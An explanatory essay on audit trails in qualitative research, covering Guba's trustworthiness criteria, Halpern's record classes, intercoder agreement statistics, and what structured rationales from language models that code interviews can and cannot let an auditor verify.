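# What Audit Trails in Qualitative Research Teach About Auditing Model-Generated Rationales

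## Interpretations, codes and stated reasons

Qualitative research studies people and events through words more than numbers, using interviews, people's own writing and observers' notes. It suits questions about why something happens. *How to use and assess qualitative research methods* (Busetto, Wick and Gumbinger, 2020) gives the example of Aboriginal patients in Australia who reached specialist hospital services late or not at all. A count would have shown how many, and could have tested explanations that researchers already suspected. Interviews with patients and staff revealed that transport was one of the main barriers, as some towns had no bus to the hospital.

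Scholars have never settled on one definition of qualitative research. *What is Qualitative in Qualitative Research* (Aspers and Corte, 2019) gathers descriptions from the field's own literature, and several of the writers it quotes doubt that a single definition is possible. But the descriptions repeatedly mention interpretation, in which someone reads a passage and decides what it means.

That makes the work hard to check, because a reader of the finished study sees the decision and little of what led to it. Qualitative researchers responded by keeping audit trails, records made during a study that let an outsider follow how its findings came about. Language models now do some of the reading. A model can attach a quotation, a reason and a level of confidence to each interpretation, and the result looks much like an entry in an audit trail. Whether it lets a third party verify how the model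 reached the interpretation depends on what "verify" means.

### Coding and codebooks

Most of this work relies on coding. The analyst reads a transcript and gives each relevant passage a short label, called a code, that records what the analyst takes the passage to mean. Arthur, in *Qualitative Coding*, a university textbook chapter, compares codes to hashtags. Like hashtags, codes help with sorting. The analyst can pull every remark about waiting times out of forty interviews, read them side by side, and then group related codes into broader themes. But people choose the hashtags for their own posts, while codes are chosen by the analyst, who may have misunderstood the speaker. Arthur also points out that many qualitative projects don't use coding.

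A codebook lists the codes with their definitions and rules of use. *Attempting rigour and replicability in thematic analysis of qualitative research data* (Roberts, Dowell and Nie, 2019) prints two entries from its codebook for interviews with general practitioners and acupuncturists in New Zealand, who share patients but seldom talk to each other. Each entry has a label, a definition, a description, qualifications or exclusions, and an example from the interviews. "Fear of rejection" covers anxiety about being cut off, demeaned or isolated, in patients or practitioners, with or without good grounds. The example comes from an acupuncturist whose clients hide their treatment from their doctor. "Feelings of inferiority" covers a sense of division or unequal power, but only between clinicians, so it does not apply to a patient who feels talked down to by a doctor.

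Roberts and colleagues drafted their codes from the research literature, an earlier survey and a first look at the interviews. They revised the draft whenever the transcripts contained something it did not cover, and went through many versions before agreeing on a final one. Anyone who later checks a coded passage therefore needs to know which version the coder used.

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) argue in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* that even with a good codebook, two careful coders can read the same passage differently without either making a mistake, because some texts admit more than one reading. A mechanical rule, such as counting a keyword, would remove the disagreement, but it would measure the keyword instead of the concept. The three researchers, all doctoral students, coded 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies and gave 13 language models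 the same instructions. Recent models agreed with the human coders about as often as the humans agreed with one another, and the models disagreed most over the texts that had also divided the humans. A disagreement between a model and a human coder therefore does not by itself show that the model erred.

### Asking a model for a code and a reason

To have a model code a passage, a researcher gives it a prompt containing the codebook, the passage and the required form of the answer. Nakamura and colleagues used prompts with seven parts: a role for the model, the topic, a description of the study and its data, the definition of the category, the rules for applying it, the wording of the labels, and an instruction to reason step by step.

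Models can also write the codebook. In *Who Writes the Codebook?*, Tamme, Hantel and Schepers (2026) gave eight models the same 15 interviews on each of six workplace themes. They asked for a label, a definition, the content to include, the near misses to exclude, and a short example for every code, which are much the same parts as in the New Zealand codebook. The models divided the material differently. On workload, Claude Opus 4.8 had five codes, including working hours, protected time and recovery, and stress or energy, while GPT-4.1 had three broader ones. A remark about long evenings at the office can therefore end up under different labels even if no one disagrees about what the speaker meant.

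When Tamme and colleagues had the models apply the codes, they asked only for the codes. Many researchers want more. *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus* (Kim and Mitchell, 2026) reviewed 118 papers for what people need from automated coding tools, and two of the needs it identified were reasons and evidence for each code, and some indication of how uncertain the code is. In their own prompts, Kim and Mitchell told the model to justify each decision and let it answer that a code was present, absent or undecidable.

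A structured rationale is a reason of this kind divided into fixed fields, typically the code, a quotation, a justification and a confidence level. This format lets software reject answers with an empty field, sort answers by confidence, and check that the quotation appears word for word in the transcript. It is harder for software to assess whether the justification is good.

Jeldtoft and Yousef (2026), in *Designing an Auditable LLM-Supported Workflow for Qualitative Thematic Analysis*, ran a small open model on Danish interviews about family life, using a fixed output schema so that codes came with justifications. In one excerpt, a grandmother remembers a brewery job at 10 kroner an hour, then a rise of 2 kroner, and says, "A good life. A wonderful life." The model assigned three codes, including "positive life experience", which it justified by citing her good life and happy family. The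 printed excerpt doesn't mention a happy family. Perhaps the model assumed one before she had described it, as she was then expecting questions about her children. In a separate blind comparison, two experts rated the model's justifications at 3.80 out of 5 on average and those of human coders at 2.73. The comparison used only five passages, too few to rank the model against human coders, and even justifications rated highly for clear reasoning still need to be checked against the transcript.

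The order of the fields varies. The prompt template in *LLM or Human?* (2026) puts the quotation first, then the definition of a code, then the code itself. In *Scaling Qualitative Analysis with Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) set out four steps for scoring how well mathematics teachers explained certain concepts in interviews: find the relevant text, compare it with the definition, judge the strength of the evidence, and only then choose a score.

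In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right*, Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues (2026) instead asked for a label, with a concise explanation in a field named "Reasoning". They distinguish such an explanation, which justifies a label, from a reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes while working on a task, before it answers. They do not assume that the explanation reflects what happened inside the model.

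As of 2026, researchers use rationales like these well beyond interviews. Ahtisham and colleagues had four models label what teachers were doing in mathematics lessons, such as restating a pupil's answer or pressing for a reason, which produced 30,300 labels with explanations. In *Affording Process Auditability with QualAnalyzer* (2026), Lu, Rodriguez-Ramirez and colleagues had a model score school essays and support each score with a written justification and quotations. They used a browser tool that stores the prompt, input and output for every text. In *RAELM* (2026), a study in software architecture, the first author still coded fourteen interviews by hand before using Claude Opus 5 to cross-check the result.

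### A nurse who stopped reporting

In an invented hospital interview about near misses (errors that luck or a timely intervention keeps from harming the patient), a nurse says, "I stopped filing near-miss reports. Nothing came back, and my manager would just sigh." A model reads the passage with a codebook and returns this record.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Code | reporting seems futile |
| Quotation | "Nothing came back" |
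| Justification | The nurse gave up reporting because earlier reports had brought no response. |
| Confidence | high |

Another analyst might choose the code "discouraged by the manager" and quote the sigh. Real interviews support both possibilities, and the invented nurse touches on both in one sentence. Lee (2021), in *Understanding nurses' experiences with near‐miss error reporting omissions in large hospitals*, spoke with nine South Korean nurses about near misses that went unreported. Some had never heard what became of a report, and Lee grouped their remarks under disappointment with the results of reporting. Others dreaded what fellow nurses or subordinates would think of them. Lee put "You embarrass me" under humiliation, within a separate theme, fear of reporting.

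The choice matters because a hospital that reads "reporting seems futile" across its interviews will start sending feedback on reports, while one that reads "discouraged by the manager" has a problem with its managers. Near misses are not rare, and formal reporting in operating rooms remains limited. *Perceived reporting-system function, reporting barriers, and formal near-miss reporting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 2,200 operating room nurses at one Chinese hospital, of whom 1,551 had seen at least one near miss within twelve months.

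Some codebooks allow several codes for one passage, in which case both labels could stand. Even then, the record is more definite than the passage about what mainly stopped the nurse. It quotes the nurse accurately, but its justification adds a "because" that the nurse never said. The nurse listed three facts (the reports stopped, nothing came back, the manager sighed) without saying how they were connected. The record omits the sigh, so someone who saw only the table would not know that a rival reading existed. It also gives no scale or grounds for "high".

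### Three questions for an auditor

An auditor is a competent third party who examines a study's records and reports on them. An auditor reading the nurse's record may want to know any of three things.

- Was the process consistent, and did the researchers explain its changes? This is a question of dependability.
- Do the data support the interpretation? This is a question of confirmability.
- Did the stated reason produce the interpretation? This is a question of faithfulness.

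Dependability and confirmability are two of the criteria that the methodologists Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba proposed for qualitative research. Korstjens and Moser (2017), in *Practical guidance to qualitative research*, still recommend these criteria to health researchers, arguing that quantitative standards such as reliability and objectivity do not suit qualitative work. Faithfulness comes from research on explaining the output of machine learning models.

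Consistency is the easiest quality to demonstrate, but it does not settle the other questions. Suppose the researcher runs the same model on the nurse's words a hundred times, keeps every log, and gets "reporting seems futile" each time. The process is in good order, but the code may still misread the nurse every time. Tamme and colleagues give this caution about their own measurements, in which each model's codes matched from run to run more closely than they matched the other models' codes, even when all the models applied the same codebook. A second model might return "discouraged by the manager" just as steadily, and repetition would not show the auditor which code the passage better supports.

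A disorderly process can also produce a sound interpretation. The researcher may have reworded the prompt one day, switched models the next and recorded neither change, yet the code may still fit the nurse's words. But without those records, the auditor cannot explain why last week's interviews were coded differently.

Support from the data also doesn't show how the model chose the code. "Nothing came back" is reasonable evidence for futility, and an auditor with the transcript can quickly confirm that. But the model may have learned from texts on hospital safety that nurses who stop reporting usually complain about missing feedback. The opening words, "I stopped filing near-miss reports", could then have been enough to produce the code, with the quotation picked to match it. The record would look the same in both cases, so someone has to do more than read it to tell them apart, for instance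 by changing the passage and seeing whether the code changes too.

Even if the stated reason is faithful, and the words "Nothing came back" did produce the code, the reading may still be wrong. Tamme and colleagues gave their models only the respondents' words, without the interviewer's questions, and they acknowledge that this can obscure the meaning. If the interviewer had just asked, "And how did your manager take it?", "nothing came back" may describe the manager's silence, with the sigh as the rest of the answer.

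## What an audit trail contains and how an audit is done

The idea of auditing a qualitative study dates from the late 1970s. Egon Guba, a professor of education at Indiana University, wanted journal referees, funders and dissertation committees to judge such studies fairly, but they found this hard. They knew how to judge an experiment by asking whether it used a random sample and a control group. A researcher who planned to spend months in a school, choosing each interviewee based on the last interview, could not answer such questions in advance. Guba (1981), in *Criteria for Assessing the Trustworthiness of Naturalistic Inquiries*, expected reviewers to tar this kind of work "with the brush of 'sloppy research'".

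A more specific complaint about bias lay behind the one about sloppiness. Survey researchers and experimenters put a questionnaire or a measuring device between themselves and the people they study. In the work Guba defended, the researcher was the instrument, so a critic could fairly ask whether the findings came from the interviews or from the researcher's own leanings. Guba admitted that his colleagues had done little to answer this. They built in safeguards by intuition and had never tried systematically to write them down. He called his own attempt "primitive" and hoped others would soon replace it.

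Guba called this kind of work naturalistic inquiry. It takes place where people live and work, and its design develops as the researcher learns more. It also assumes that people in the same situation may each live with a different version of it. He called the conventional approach "rationalistic". He had earlier called it "scientific", but dropped the word because readers concluded that naturalistic inquiry was not science.

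### Four criteria

Guba began with four concerns that apply to any kind of study. Conventional research already had a term for each, and he gave each a matching term for qualitative research.

| Concern | What a reader wants to know | Conventional term | Guba's term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth value | Are the findings true for the people studied, in their own setting? | Internal validity | Credibility |
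| Applicability | Might the findings hold in other settings or for other people? | External validity, generalizability | Transferability |
| Consistency | Would a repeat of the study, with similar people in a similar setting, give the same findings? | Reliability | Dependability |
| Neutrality | Do the findings come from the people and conditions studied, and not from the researcher's biases or interests? | Objectivity | Confirmability |

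Guba's new terms also change what a researcher has to demonstrate. To establish credibility, the researcher has to ask the people studied whether the findings match how they see things. Guba called this a member check and considered it the most important single step a researcher can take. In the invented hospital study, the researcher would go back to the nurse with the label "reporting seems futile" and ask whether that was why the reports stopped.

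Judging transferability is partly the reader's job. The researcher cannot promise that a finding from one hospital will hold in another, but can describe the first hospital in enough detail for someone who knows the second to compare them.

Dependability allows for changes in the human instrument during a study. An interviewer gets tired, which is a fault, but also gets better at understanding what people mean. Guba therefore asked for "trackable variance", meaning changes that someone can trace to a source, instead of results that never vary.

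For confirmability, he judged neutrality by the data rather than by the researcher. Someone else must be able to examine the data and confirm that they support the findings. Nobody has to certify that the researcher has no prejudices, which would be a hopeless task.

### An idea from accounting

Conventional researchers check consistency by repeating a measurement, and Guba looked for a similar check for naturalistic studies. One option was to study the same question by several methods and see whether the results agreed. Another was to split the research team and its sources in half and have each half work separately. But the design of a naturalistic study changes as it proceeds, so the two halves would soon be doing different studies. Guba therefore wanted them to compare notes at important points, perhaps every day, which would leave them little independence.

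In 1985 Guba and Yvonna Lincoln published *Naturalistic Inquiry*, the book later researchers usually cite for the audit trail. The University of Connecticut's *Trustworthiness*, a teaching summary of the book, marks the split team as "not recommended" and calls the case for using several methods "still arguable". It includes no such reservation about the audit.

Guba modeled the audit on financial accounting. He wrote that an auditor from Price Waterhouse who examines the books of General Electric has two jobs. The first is to check that the company keeps its books by a method the accounting profession accepts and has not engaged in "creative accounting". The second is to check the bottom line by making sure that a document supports every entry and that the addition is correct.

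Guba turned these jobs into two audits of a study. A dependability audit examines the process, meaning how the researcher collected, analysed and interpreted the data, and whether those procedures fall within accepted practice. A confirmability audit examines the product. The data correspond to the supporting documents in a financial audit, and the interpretation corresponds to the addition. The auditor checks that every interpretation is supported by data and consistent with the data available. One outsider can do both audits at the same time, as financial auditors usually do.

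The comparison with accounting is weaker in two ways. The nurse's words support at least two codes, so an auditor cannot check an interpretation by redoing it, as one would a sum with a single correct total. Accountants also had agreed rules for keeping books. Guba asked the auditor to compare a study with generally accepted practice, but also explained that researchers had hardly begun to write their practice down. An early auditor therefore had to decide much of what counted as acceptable while doing the audit.

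### The records

An auditor who arrives after a study has ended depends on the records the researcher kept. Guba called these records an "audit trail" and named two parts: documents, such as the actual interview notes, and a running account of the process, such as a daily journal.

Halpern worked this out in much more detail in a 1983 dissertation at Indiana University, *Auditing Naturalistic Inquiries*. Lincoln and Guba adopted Halpern's six classes of record in their book, and the Connecticut summary gives examples of each. The right-hand column below applies the six classes to the invented hospital study, with a human researcher doing the coding.

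| Class of record | Examples | In the hospital study |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Field notes, video recordings, documents, survey results | The recording and transcript of the nurse's interview |
| Data reduction and analysis products | Write-ups of notes, summaries, working hypotheses, hunches | A two-line summary of the interview, and a hunch that silence matters more than blame |
| Data reconstruction and synthesis products | Themes, findings, the final report | The theme "reporting seems futile" and the chapter about it |
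| Process notes | Notes on method, on trustworthiness and on the audit trail itself | A note of the day the researcher split one code into two, with the reason |
| Material on intentions and dispositions | The research proposal, personal notes, expectations | A page written before the first interview, predicting that managers discourage reports |
| Instrument development information | Pilot studies, draft forms, preliminary schedules | The first list of interview questions and the revised list |

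Guba's two parts would have covered most of this if a researcher interpreted them broadly. Halpern's classes are more demanding because they separate the stages between an interview and a finding. If the final report never mentions the manager's sigh, an auditor with only the transcript and the report can see that it was omitted, but not at what stage or why. With the intermediate records, the auditor may discover that the two-line summary left it out and that the researcher built the theme from the summaries without returning to the transcripts. That would be a fault in the process that might affect other interviews too. Or the auditor may find a note explaining why the researcher treated the sigh as secondary.

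An auditor can use the other records to trace the data forward to the findings, and the material on intentions, which includes the proposal and the early predictions, to compare the findings with what the researcher expected or hoped to find. An auditor who knows the predictions can look harder at the passages that should have counted against them, though a study that confirms every prediction isn't necessarily biased.

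Carcary (2009), in *The Research Audit Trial*, gives almost the same six classes, with the broader label "preliminary development information" for the last. Carcary studied a new student administration system at five Irish institutes of technology and published two trails for the project. A physical trail documents the stages of the research and the main decisions about method, and an intellectual trail records how the researcher's thinking changed. A researcher might have the first without the second, with perfect files of transcripts and coding tables but no record of when or why one explanation replaced another.

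The structured rationale that a model returned for the nurse covers very little of Halpern's classes. Its code and justification are products of analysis, and its quotation is a small piece of raw data. The researchers would have to supply the rest. The prompt and the drafts of the codebook belong with the development of the instrument, and the reasons for changing them belong in the process notes. A tool that stores every prompt, input and output, like the one Lu and colleagues used for school essays, collects part of this automatically, but researchers still have to write down why they reworded a prompt.

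### The journal and its safeguards

The researcher's journal matters most to the intellectual side of the trail. Guba recommended that researchers write down their introspections in it every day. He considered the journal indispensable to what he called practising reflexivity, which meant disclosing the assumptions that shaped their questions and how they presented their findings. Research reports normally discuss the problem and the method, but Guba agreed with the sociologist Shulamit Reinharz that they should also discuss the researcher, including any changes in the researcher's outlook during the study.

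In *Naturalistic Inquiry*, the journal has three parts: a daily schedule with the practical arrangements of the study, a personal diary for reflections and speculation, and a log of decisions about method with the reasons for them. For the hospital study, the schedule might record that the interview took place at the end of a night shift. In the diary, the researcher might express irritation with the manager, who had cancelled two appointments. In the log, the researcher would explain why they decided to start asking every nurse about feedback.

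A journal can also reveal flaws in the researcher's work. Guba gave the example of a researcher who, after six months at a site, still describes the local people in the same terms as at the start. Such a researcher has probably kept seeing the place through early preconceptions and learned nothing from being there. An auditor could notice this by comparing the early pages with the late ones, without knowing anything about the place.

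A journal is useful as evidence only if its author could not have rewritten it afterwards. To guard against suspicion of rewriting, a researcher can write in a bound book, date and initial the pages, and show the entries to a witness. Someone else can also record what the researcher expected at the start.

Each of these precautions makes a particular kind of tampering harder. Removing a page from a bound book leaves a gap, and dated, initialled pages make it difficult to add an entry later. A witness can confirm that an entry existed by a certain day. Someone other than the researcher needs to keep the record of early expectations, because the researcher can misremember them without being dishonest. Once interviews have persuaded a researcher that silence stops nurses from reporting, the researcher can easily believe they suspected this all along. If a colleague has a page from January in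 which the researcher predicted that managers would be the problem, the auditor can see that the researcher's view changed and ask which interviews changed it.

These precautions protect what the researcher wrote, but they can't supply what the researcher never wrote down or never noticed. Guba borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Abraham Kaplan between logic-in-use, how researchers actually proceed, and reconstructed logic, how they afterwards believe they proceeded. He wrote that most reconstructions do not describe the actual work adequately. He was warning readers against treating his own criteria as fixed rules, but the distinction is also a good reason to keep a daily journal. An entry written the same evening is still a reconstruction, but the researcher writes it before knowing how the study will end.

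### From first meeting to report

Lincoln and Guba also adopted Halpern's procedure for the audit itself. First, the researcher describes the study and its records to a possible auditor, and they decide whether to go on. This can happen while the study is still under way, when the researcher has time to start keeping any records that are missing.

Next the auditor gets to know the study and determines whether it can be audited. The records must be complete, understandable to an outsider, and linked so that someone can trace a sentence in the final report back to the interview behind it. An auditor of the hospital study might pick the sentence "Nurses stopped reporting because they heard nothing back" and look for the theme it belongs to, the coded passages under that theme, and the transcripts they came from. If the report cites "interview 14" and the files have no interview with that number,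 the auditor can't trace the claim to its source.

In Halpern's procedure, the auditor decides at this stage whether to continue. An incomplete trail is a good reason to stop, because the auditor would otherwise have to fill the gaps by asking the researcher what happened, and the audit would then depend on the recollections the trail was meant to replace. Stopping is different from failing the study, since an interpretation with poor records may still be right.

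If the records are good enough, the researcher and the auditor agree on the purpose of the audit, the timetable, who does what, the form of the final report, and what would make them renegotiate. The auditor then does the two jobs Guba took from accounting. To assess confirmability, the auditor traces findings back to the data and considers whether the inferences follow. To assess dependability, the auditor reviews the decisions about method, including changes of direction, and considers whether the researcher had adequate reasons for them. The auditor considers the researcher's biases in both parts.

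At the end, the auditor discusses the results with the researcher, who may point to a record the auditor missed, and then writes a report. The Connecticut summary describes this step as attesting, much as an accountant signs a statement about a company's books. Guba wanted researchers to include the audit's results in their published reports, so that readers who would never see the files could at least know what the auditor concluded.

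### Reasonable work

Guba's two audits check that the procedures fall within accepted practice and that the interpretations are consistent with the data. An auditor can therefore judge the work reasonable without independently reaching the same conclusions. This fits Guba's view that inquiry into people's lives diverges as it goes on, so two competent researchers can disagree without either being wrong.

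An auditor of the hospital study might read the transcript and prefer the interpretation "discouraged by the manager". The researcher's notes mention the sigh, but they also record that the nurse brought up the lack of response first and that several colleagues complained of the same silence without mentioning a manager. The auditor can pass the researcher's interpretation without agreeing with it, because the researcher considered the rival reading and had grounds for ranking it lower. If the notes never mentioned the sigh, the auditor would have a real objection, even if the auditor preferred "reporting seems futile".

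A 1986 definition by Sandelowski, quoted by Carcary, sets a stricter test. It calls a study auditable when another researcher can follow the investigator's decisions and could also arrive at "the same or comparable but not contradictory conclusions" from the same data, perspective and situation. Requiring the same perspective makes the test much easier to meet, since a second researcher who shares the first one's outlook is more likely to agree. Even so, the test still depends on what the second researcher could conclude. The hospital study might pass the earlier test but fail this one, because "Reporting seems futile" and "discouraged by the manager" are both defensible but conflict as answers to what mainly stopped the nurse.

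The more lenient standard suits interpretive work better, because it lets an auditor examine a judgement without treating it as the only possible one. The drawback is that two studies of the same hospital could both pass an audit and still recommend different remedies.

It also makes the quality of the auditor important. "Reasonable" has no scale, and Guba acknowledged that requiring an audit is easier than establishing what an adequate one consists of. He compared the problem to asking whether a reliability of .65 is sufficient for a paper test, or a return rate of 46 percent for a questionnaire. Only experience could answer such questions, and in 1981 nobody had much experience of auditing research.

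### What an audit leaves open

Guba used his two audits to assess only dependability and confirmability. He relied on other methods for his other two criteria, credibility and transferability.

An audit alone could not establish credibility, because the auditor works from the study's files. The nurse may have stopped reporting because a colleague had got into trouble over a report, and may not have wanted to say so on tape. The transcript, summaries and journal would then be consistent, and the auditor would find every interpretation well supported. Only the nurse could correct the mistake, perhaps during a member check. An auditor can verify that the researcher carried out such checks and recorded the answers, but that is still a check on the process. Nor could an audit establish transferability, because whether a finding would hold in another hospital depends on facts about that hospital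 that this study's files don't contain.

Guba considered the audit trail only one part of the minimum for a naturalistic study. The minimum also included member checks, a detailed description of the setting, reflexivity, and triangulation, which means comparing different sources, methods or investigators. He thought it inconceivable that a study without triangulation or member checks could persuade anyone.

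Even all of these steps together would not amount to proof. Guba thought that conventional researchers could, at least in theory, defend a study completely by controlling variables, sampling at random, repeating the measurements and keeping their distance from the subjects, provided they accepted the assumptions of their approach. The steps he recommended, which include the two audits, only raise the probability that a study deserves trust. They can persuade a critic but cannot compel one to accept the findings.

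A favourable audit doesn't guarantee a good report, either. In *Criteria for Assessing Naturalistic Inquiries as Reports*, Lincoln and Guba (1988) pointed out that their earlier criteria judged the process of inquiry and that the field still lacked criteria for the written report. A researcher could keep excellent records, treat the evidence fairly and still write a report that hospital managers couldn't follow.

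Guba had asked his readers not to turn his proposals into an orthodoxy, and others went on to revise them. Greene, Doughty and colleagues (1988) reported on audits they had experienced first-hand and offered suggestions for future ones. Later, *Auditing quality of research in social sciences* redesigned Halpern's procedure, with separate guidelines for the researcher and the auditor. Even so, Carcary found in 2009 that researchers recommended audit trails but rarely kept them.

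## Dependability: whether variation can be tracked and explained

An auditor with complete records will usually find that the analysis changed during the study. In the hospital study, a human researcher might apply the code "reporting seems futile" to most interviews from March but few from May. The difference counts as "trackable variance" in Guba's sense only if it can be divided among its sources: "so much for error, so much for reality shifts", and so much for better insight.

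Any of these could explain the hospital figures. The researcher may have coded the May interviews in a hurry and missed several complaints, which would be an error. The hospital may have begun answering reports in April, leaving nurses with less to complain about, in which case the thing under study changed. Or the researcher may have realised that nurses were describing two kinds of silence, one from the reporting system and one from the manager, and begun to code them separately. In that case the May codes are better, and someone should recode the March interviews. The auditor needs dates, codebook versions and the researcher's notes to tell which happened, because the totals alone cannot show it.

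### Reliability and agreement between coders

A reliable instrument gives the same result when someone repeats the measurement. Conventional researchers insist on this because an unstable instrument cannot be valid. Guba cited the rule that a test's validity cannot exceed the square root of its reliability, so a questionnaire with a reliability of 0.64 can have a validity of 0.80 at most. He wanted qualitative work to be consistent for the same reason, but dependability allows changes that the records explain, whereas any shift in the instrument counts as error under reliability.

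Dependability also differs from agreement between coders, which is whether two people give the same passages the same codes. A researcher who works alone has no agreement to report, but can still make a study dependable by recording each change and the reason for it. Two coders can agree perfectly in March and in May even though their shared understanding of a code drifted in between.

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of passages on which the coders match. It flatters them, because two people who ignored the passages would still match sometimes. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

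κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of passages on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used the code at their usual rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders decide whether "reporting seems futile" applies to each of 50 passages.

| | Second coder: applies | Second coder: does not apply |
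|---|---|---|
| First coder: applies | 15 | 5 |
| First coder: does not apply | 5 | 25 |

They agree on 40 passages, so pₒ is 0.80. Each applies the code to 20 of the 50, a rate of 0.4, so pₑ is 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52. Kappa is 0.28 / 0.48, or about 0.58.

When a code is rare, kappa can fall even as agreement rises. If each coder applied the code to only five passages and they matched on only one, they would agree on 42 of the 50, more than before. But chance alone would produce agreement on 41, so kappa falls to 0.11. Nakamura and colleagues found the same problem with Krippendorff's alpha, a related measure that can handle more than two coders. In four of their 14 political science studies, the category was rare and the human coders agreed on more than 85 percent of texts, but alpha was below 0.45.

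### The dispute over agreement

Qualitative researchers disagree about whether to calculate intercoder reliability. O'Connor and Joffe (2020) acknowledge this in *Intercoder Reliability in Qualitative Research*, but argue that calculating it has benefits, such as making coding more systematic and easier to communicate. For example, two coders who disagree about the manager's sigh have to check how their codebook treats managers, and may find that it doesn't cover them.

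Some critics, including the methodologist Janice Morse, think these statistics can create an illusion of rigour. Colleagues who wrote a codebook together share many understandings that they did not write down. Their agreement shows that they can work as a team, but an outsider with the same codebook might code quite differently.

Braun and Clarke, in *One size fits all?*, object on more basic grounds. They divide thematic analysis, a common way of finding patterns in interviews, into three families. In the first, several coders apply a fixed codebook and measure their agreement. In the second, researchers use a codebook more loosely and seldom treat agreement as a measure of quality. The third, which they call reflexive, has no codebook. Codes develop as the researcher thinks about the data, and the researcher's own perspective is a resource. Braun and Clarke call it "illogical, incoherent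 and ultimately meaningless" to demonstrate coding reliability in reflexive work. A second person's codes would come from a different perspective, so a mismatch would not be evidence of a mistake. They complain that journal reviewers demand agreement figures anyway, as though all thematic analysis belonged to the first family.

The objection is strongest where the interpretation depends on who is reading. McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019), in *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, ask what reliability could mean for an auto-ethnography, in which researchers write about their own experience. The objection is much weaker against a language model that applies a fixed codebook to hundreds of transcripts, because the researcher chose that method to treat every passage alike. Agreement figures make sense there, although they don't show that the codes are good.

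They can also hide how the coders came to agree. A junior coder may give way to a senior one, though many researchers assume that using several coders limits subjectivity, as Halpin (2025) notes in *Navigating Consensus in Team-Based Qualitative Research*. For dependability, the useful record is each coder's first answer and a note of how they settled the difference.

### Running the same passage again

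People who rate the same material twice are less consistent than one might expect. McHugh describes research in which individuals rated bone density X-rays more than once, with reliability coefficients from 0.15 to 0.90. A second reading is also never an exact repeat of the first, because the coder may remember the earlier answer or have learned something since.

An auditor can get much closer to a clean repeat with a model, because each run starts without any memory of the last unless the software passes on earlier answers.

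The answers may still differ. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, explain why. A model gives a score, z, to every candidate for the next piece of text, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

p(candidate) = exp(z / T) / sum of exp(z / T) over all candidates

T is the temperature, a setting that makes the probabilities more even when it is high and more uneven when it is low. The software then usually draws one candidate at random according to these probabilities. Suppose for simplicity that only two codes are possible for the nurse, and that "reporting seems futile" scores 2 and "discouraged by the manager" scores 1. The first code has a probability of 73 percent at a temperature of 1, and 88 percent at 0.5. If the software always takes the top candidate, the first code should come back practically every time,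 although the model's scores have not changed. Perfect repetition may therefore reflect the setting more than the clarity of the passage.

A single run can mislead when the software draws at random. *Prompt Engineering Strategies for LLM-based Qualitative Coding of Psychological Safety* (2026) ran each configuration ten times on texts from software engineering communities. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, kappa against the human codes ranged from 0.363 to 0.468 with the same prompt. On a common verbal scale, the lower figure counts as "fair" agreement and the higher as "moderate", so a team with one run could have reported either. *Introducing HALC* (2025) had models code 100 online comments 50 times with each prompt and found that five repetitions already gave robust scores. That result concerns a prompt's average performance, and five runs may still be too few to decide how to code one difficult passage.

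### Two passes through 23 interviews

QualAnalyzer, the browser tool that Lu and colleagues used for school essays, makes this kind of checking routine. It takes a spreadsheet with one segment of text per row, sends each segment to the model separately with a standard prompt, and writes the answer into the same row. It also records the model, prompt, rows and time of each run. An auditor can therefore match each answer to what the model received. Researchers often paste a whole set of transcripts into a chatbot and ask for themes instead, which leaves no record of the passages behind each conclusion.

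The drawback is that the model cannot connect one segment with another. A code that depends on a pattern across a whole interview does not fit this design unless the researcher makes the interview a single segment.

Lu and colleagues tried the tool on two sets of material, running GPT 5.2 twice on each. The first was the school essays, which the model scored on a six-point scale. Its scores were highly consistent between the two runs.

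The second was a published collection of interviews about how researchers store and share data. The team chose three codes and had to look up their definitions in the original researcher's dissertation, because the published codebook gave only labels. For each interview, the model marked whether the code was present, counted the mentions and quoted them. The team entered each interview as a separate segment, without dividing it into passages. They excluded three incomplete transcripts, leaving 23.

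The two passes always agreed on whether a code was present in a transcript, for a kappa of 1.000 on all three codes. Their counts of mentions matched exactly in 83 to 87 percent of transcripts and differed by one in the rest. With so few transcripts, one changed answer can lower kappa sharply. The model found the ethics board code in 21 of the 23, and one change there would have brought kappa below 0.8.

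The comparison with the original human coding was less tidy.

| Code | Interviews with the code: model | Interviews with the code: human | Mentions: model | Mentions: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation and metadata | 10 | 9 | 17–19 | 11 |
| Ethics board (IRB) | 21 | 22 | 43–44 | 33 |
| Consent language and procedures | 15 | 15 | 40–41 | 28 |

The human figures cover 30 interviews and the model's only 23, so the model counted more mentions in less material. This difference also makes the close match in the number of interviews weaker evidence than it looks. Lu and colleagues don't explain the extra mentions. The model may have overcounted, or the human coder may have treated a long exchange about consent as one mention where the model counted three. Someone could find out by checking the stored quotations, but Lu and colleagues also point out that a researcher can produce the whole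 trail without ever reading it.

### Texts that divide people and models

A difference between a model and a person is easier to interpret if other people coded the same text. Nakamura and colleagues could compare models with multiple human coders in all 14 of their studies. In the seven studies where the humans agreed most, their average alpha with one another was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, scored between 0.47 and 0.64 against them. In the other seven, the humans' average was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44.

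To see where the disagreements fell, the researchers set one human aside, checked whether the other two agreed on a text, and then compared each model with the person set aside. In the more reliable studies, models matched that person on 89 percent of the texts where the other two agreed and on 66 percent of those where they disagreed.

The human coders disagreed about one text from a speech to the United Nations about the Maldives. The text described climate change as a threat to the survival of the people, and the coders had to decide whether this presented it as an international security threat. Their codebook listed existential harm as a borderline case.

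If unclear rules cause such splits, clearer rules should reduce them. The researchers rewrote the codebook for one study, which examined the advice American officials gave during Cold War crises, and human agreement on the same texts rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Most recent models also improved, though two small ones did worse with the longer instructions. This variation can be traced to the codebook. The new rules may still be wrong, since a codebook can raise agreement by forcing unclear texts into a category. The three coders also had no training or practice round, so an experienced team might have started with higher agreement.

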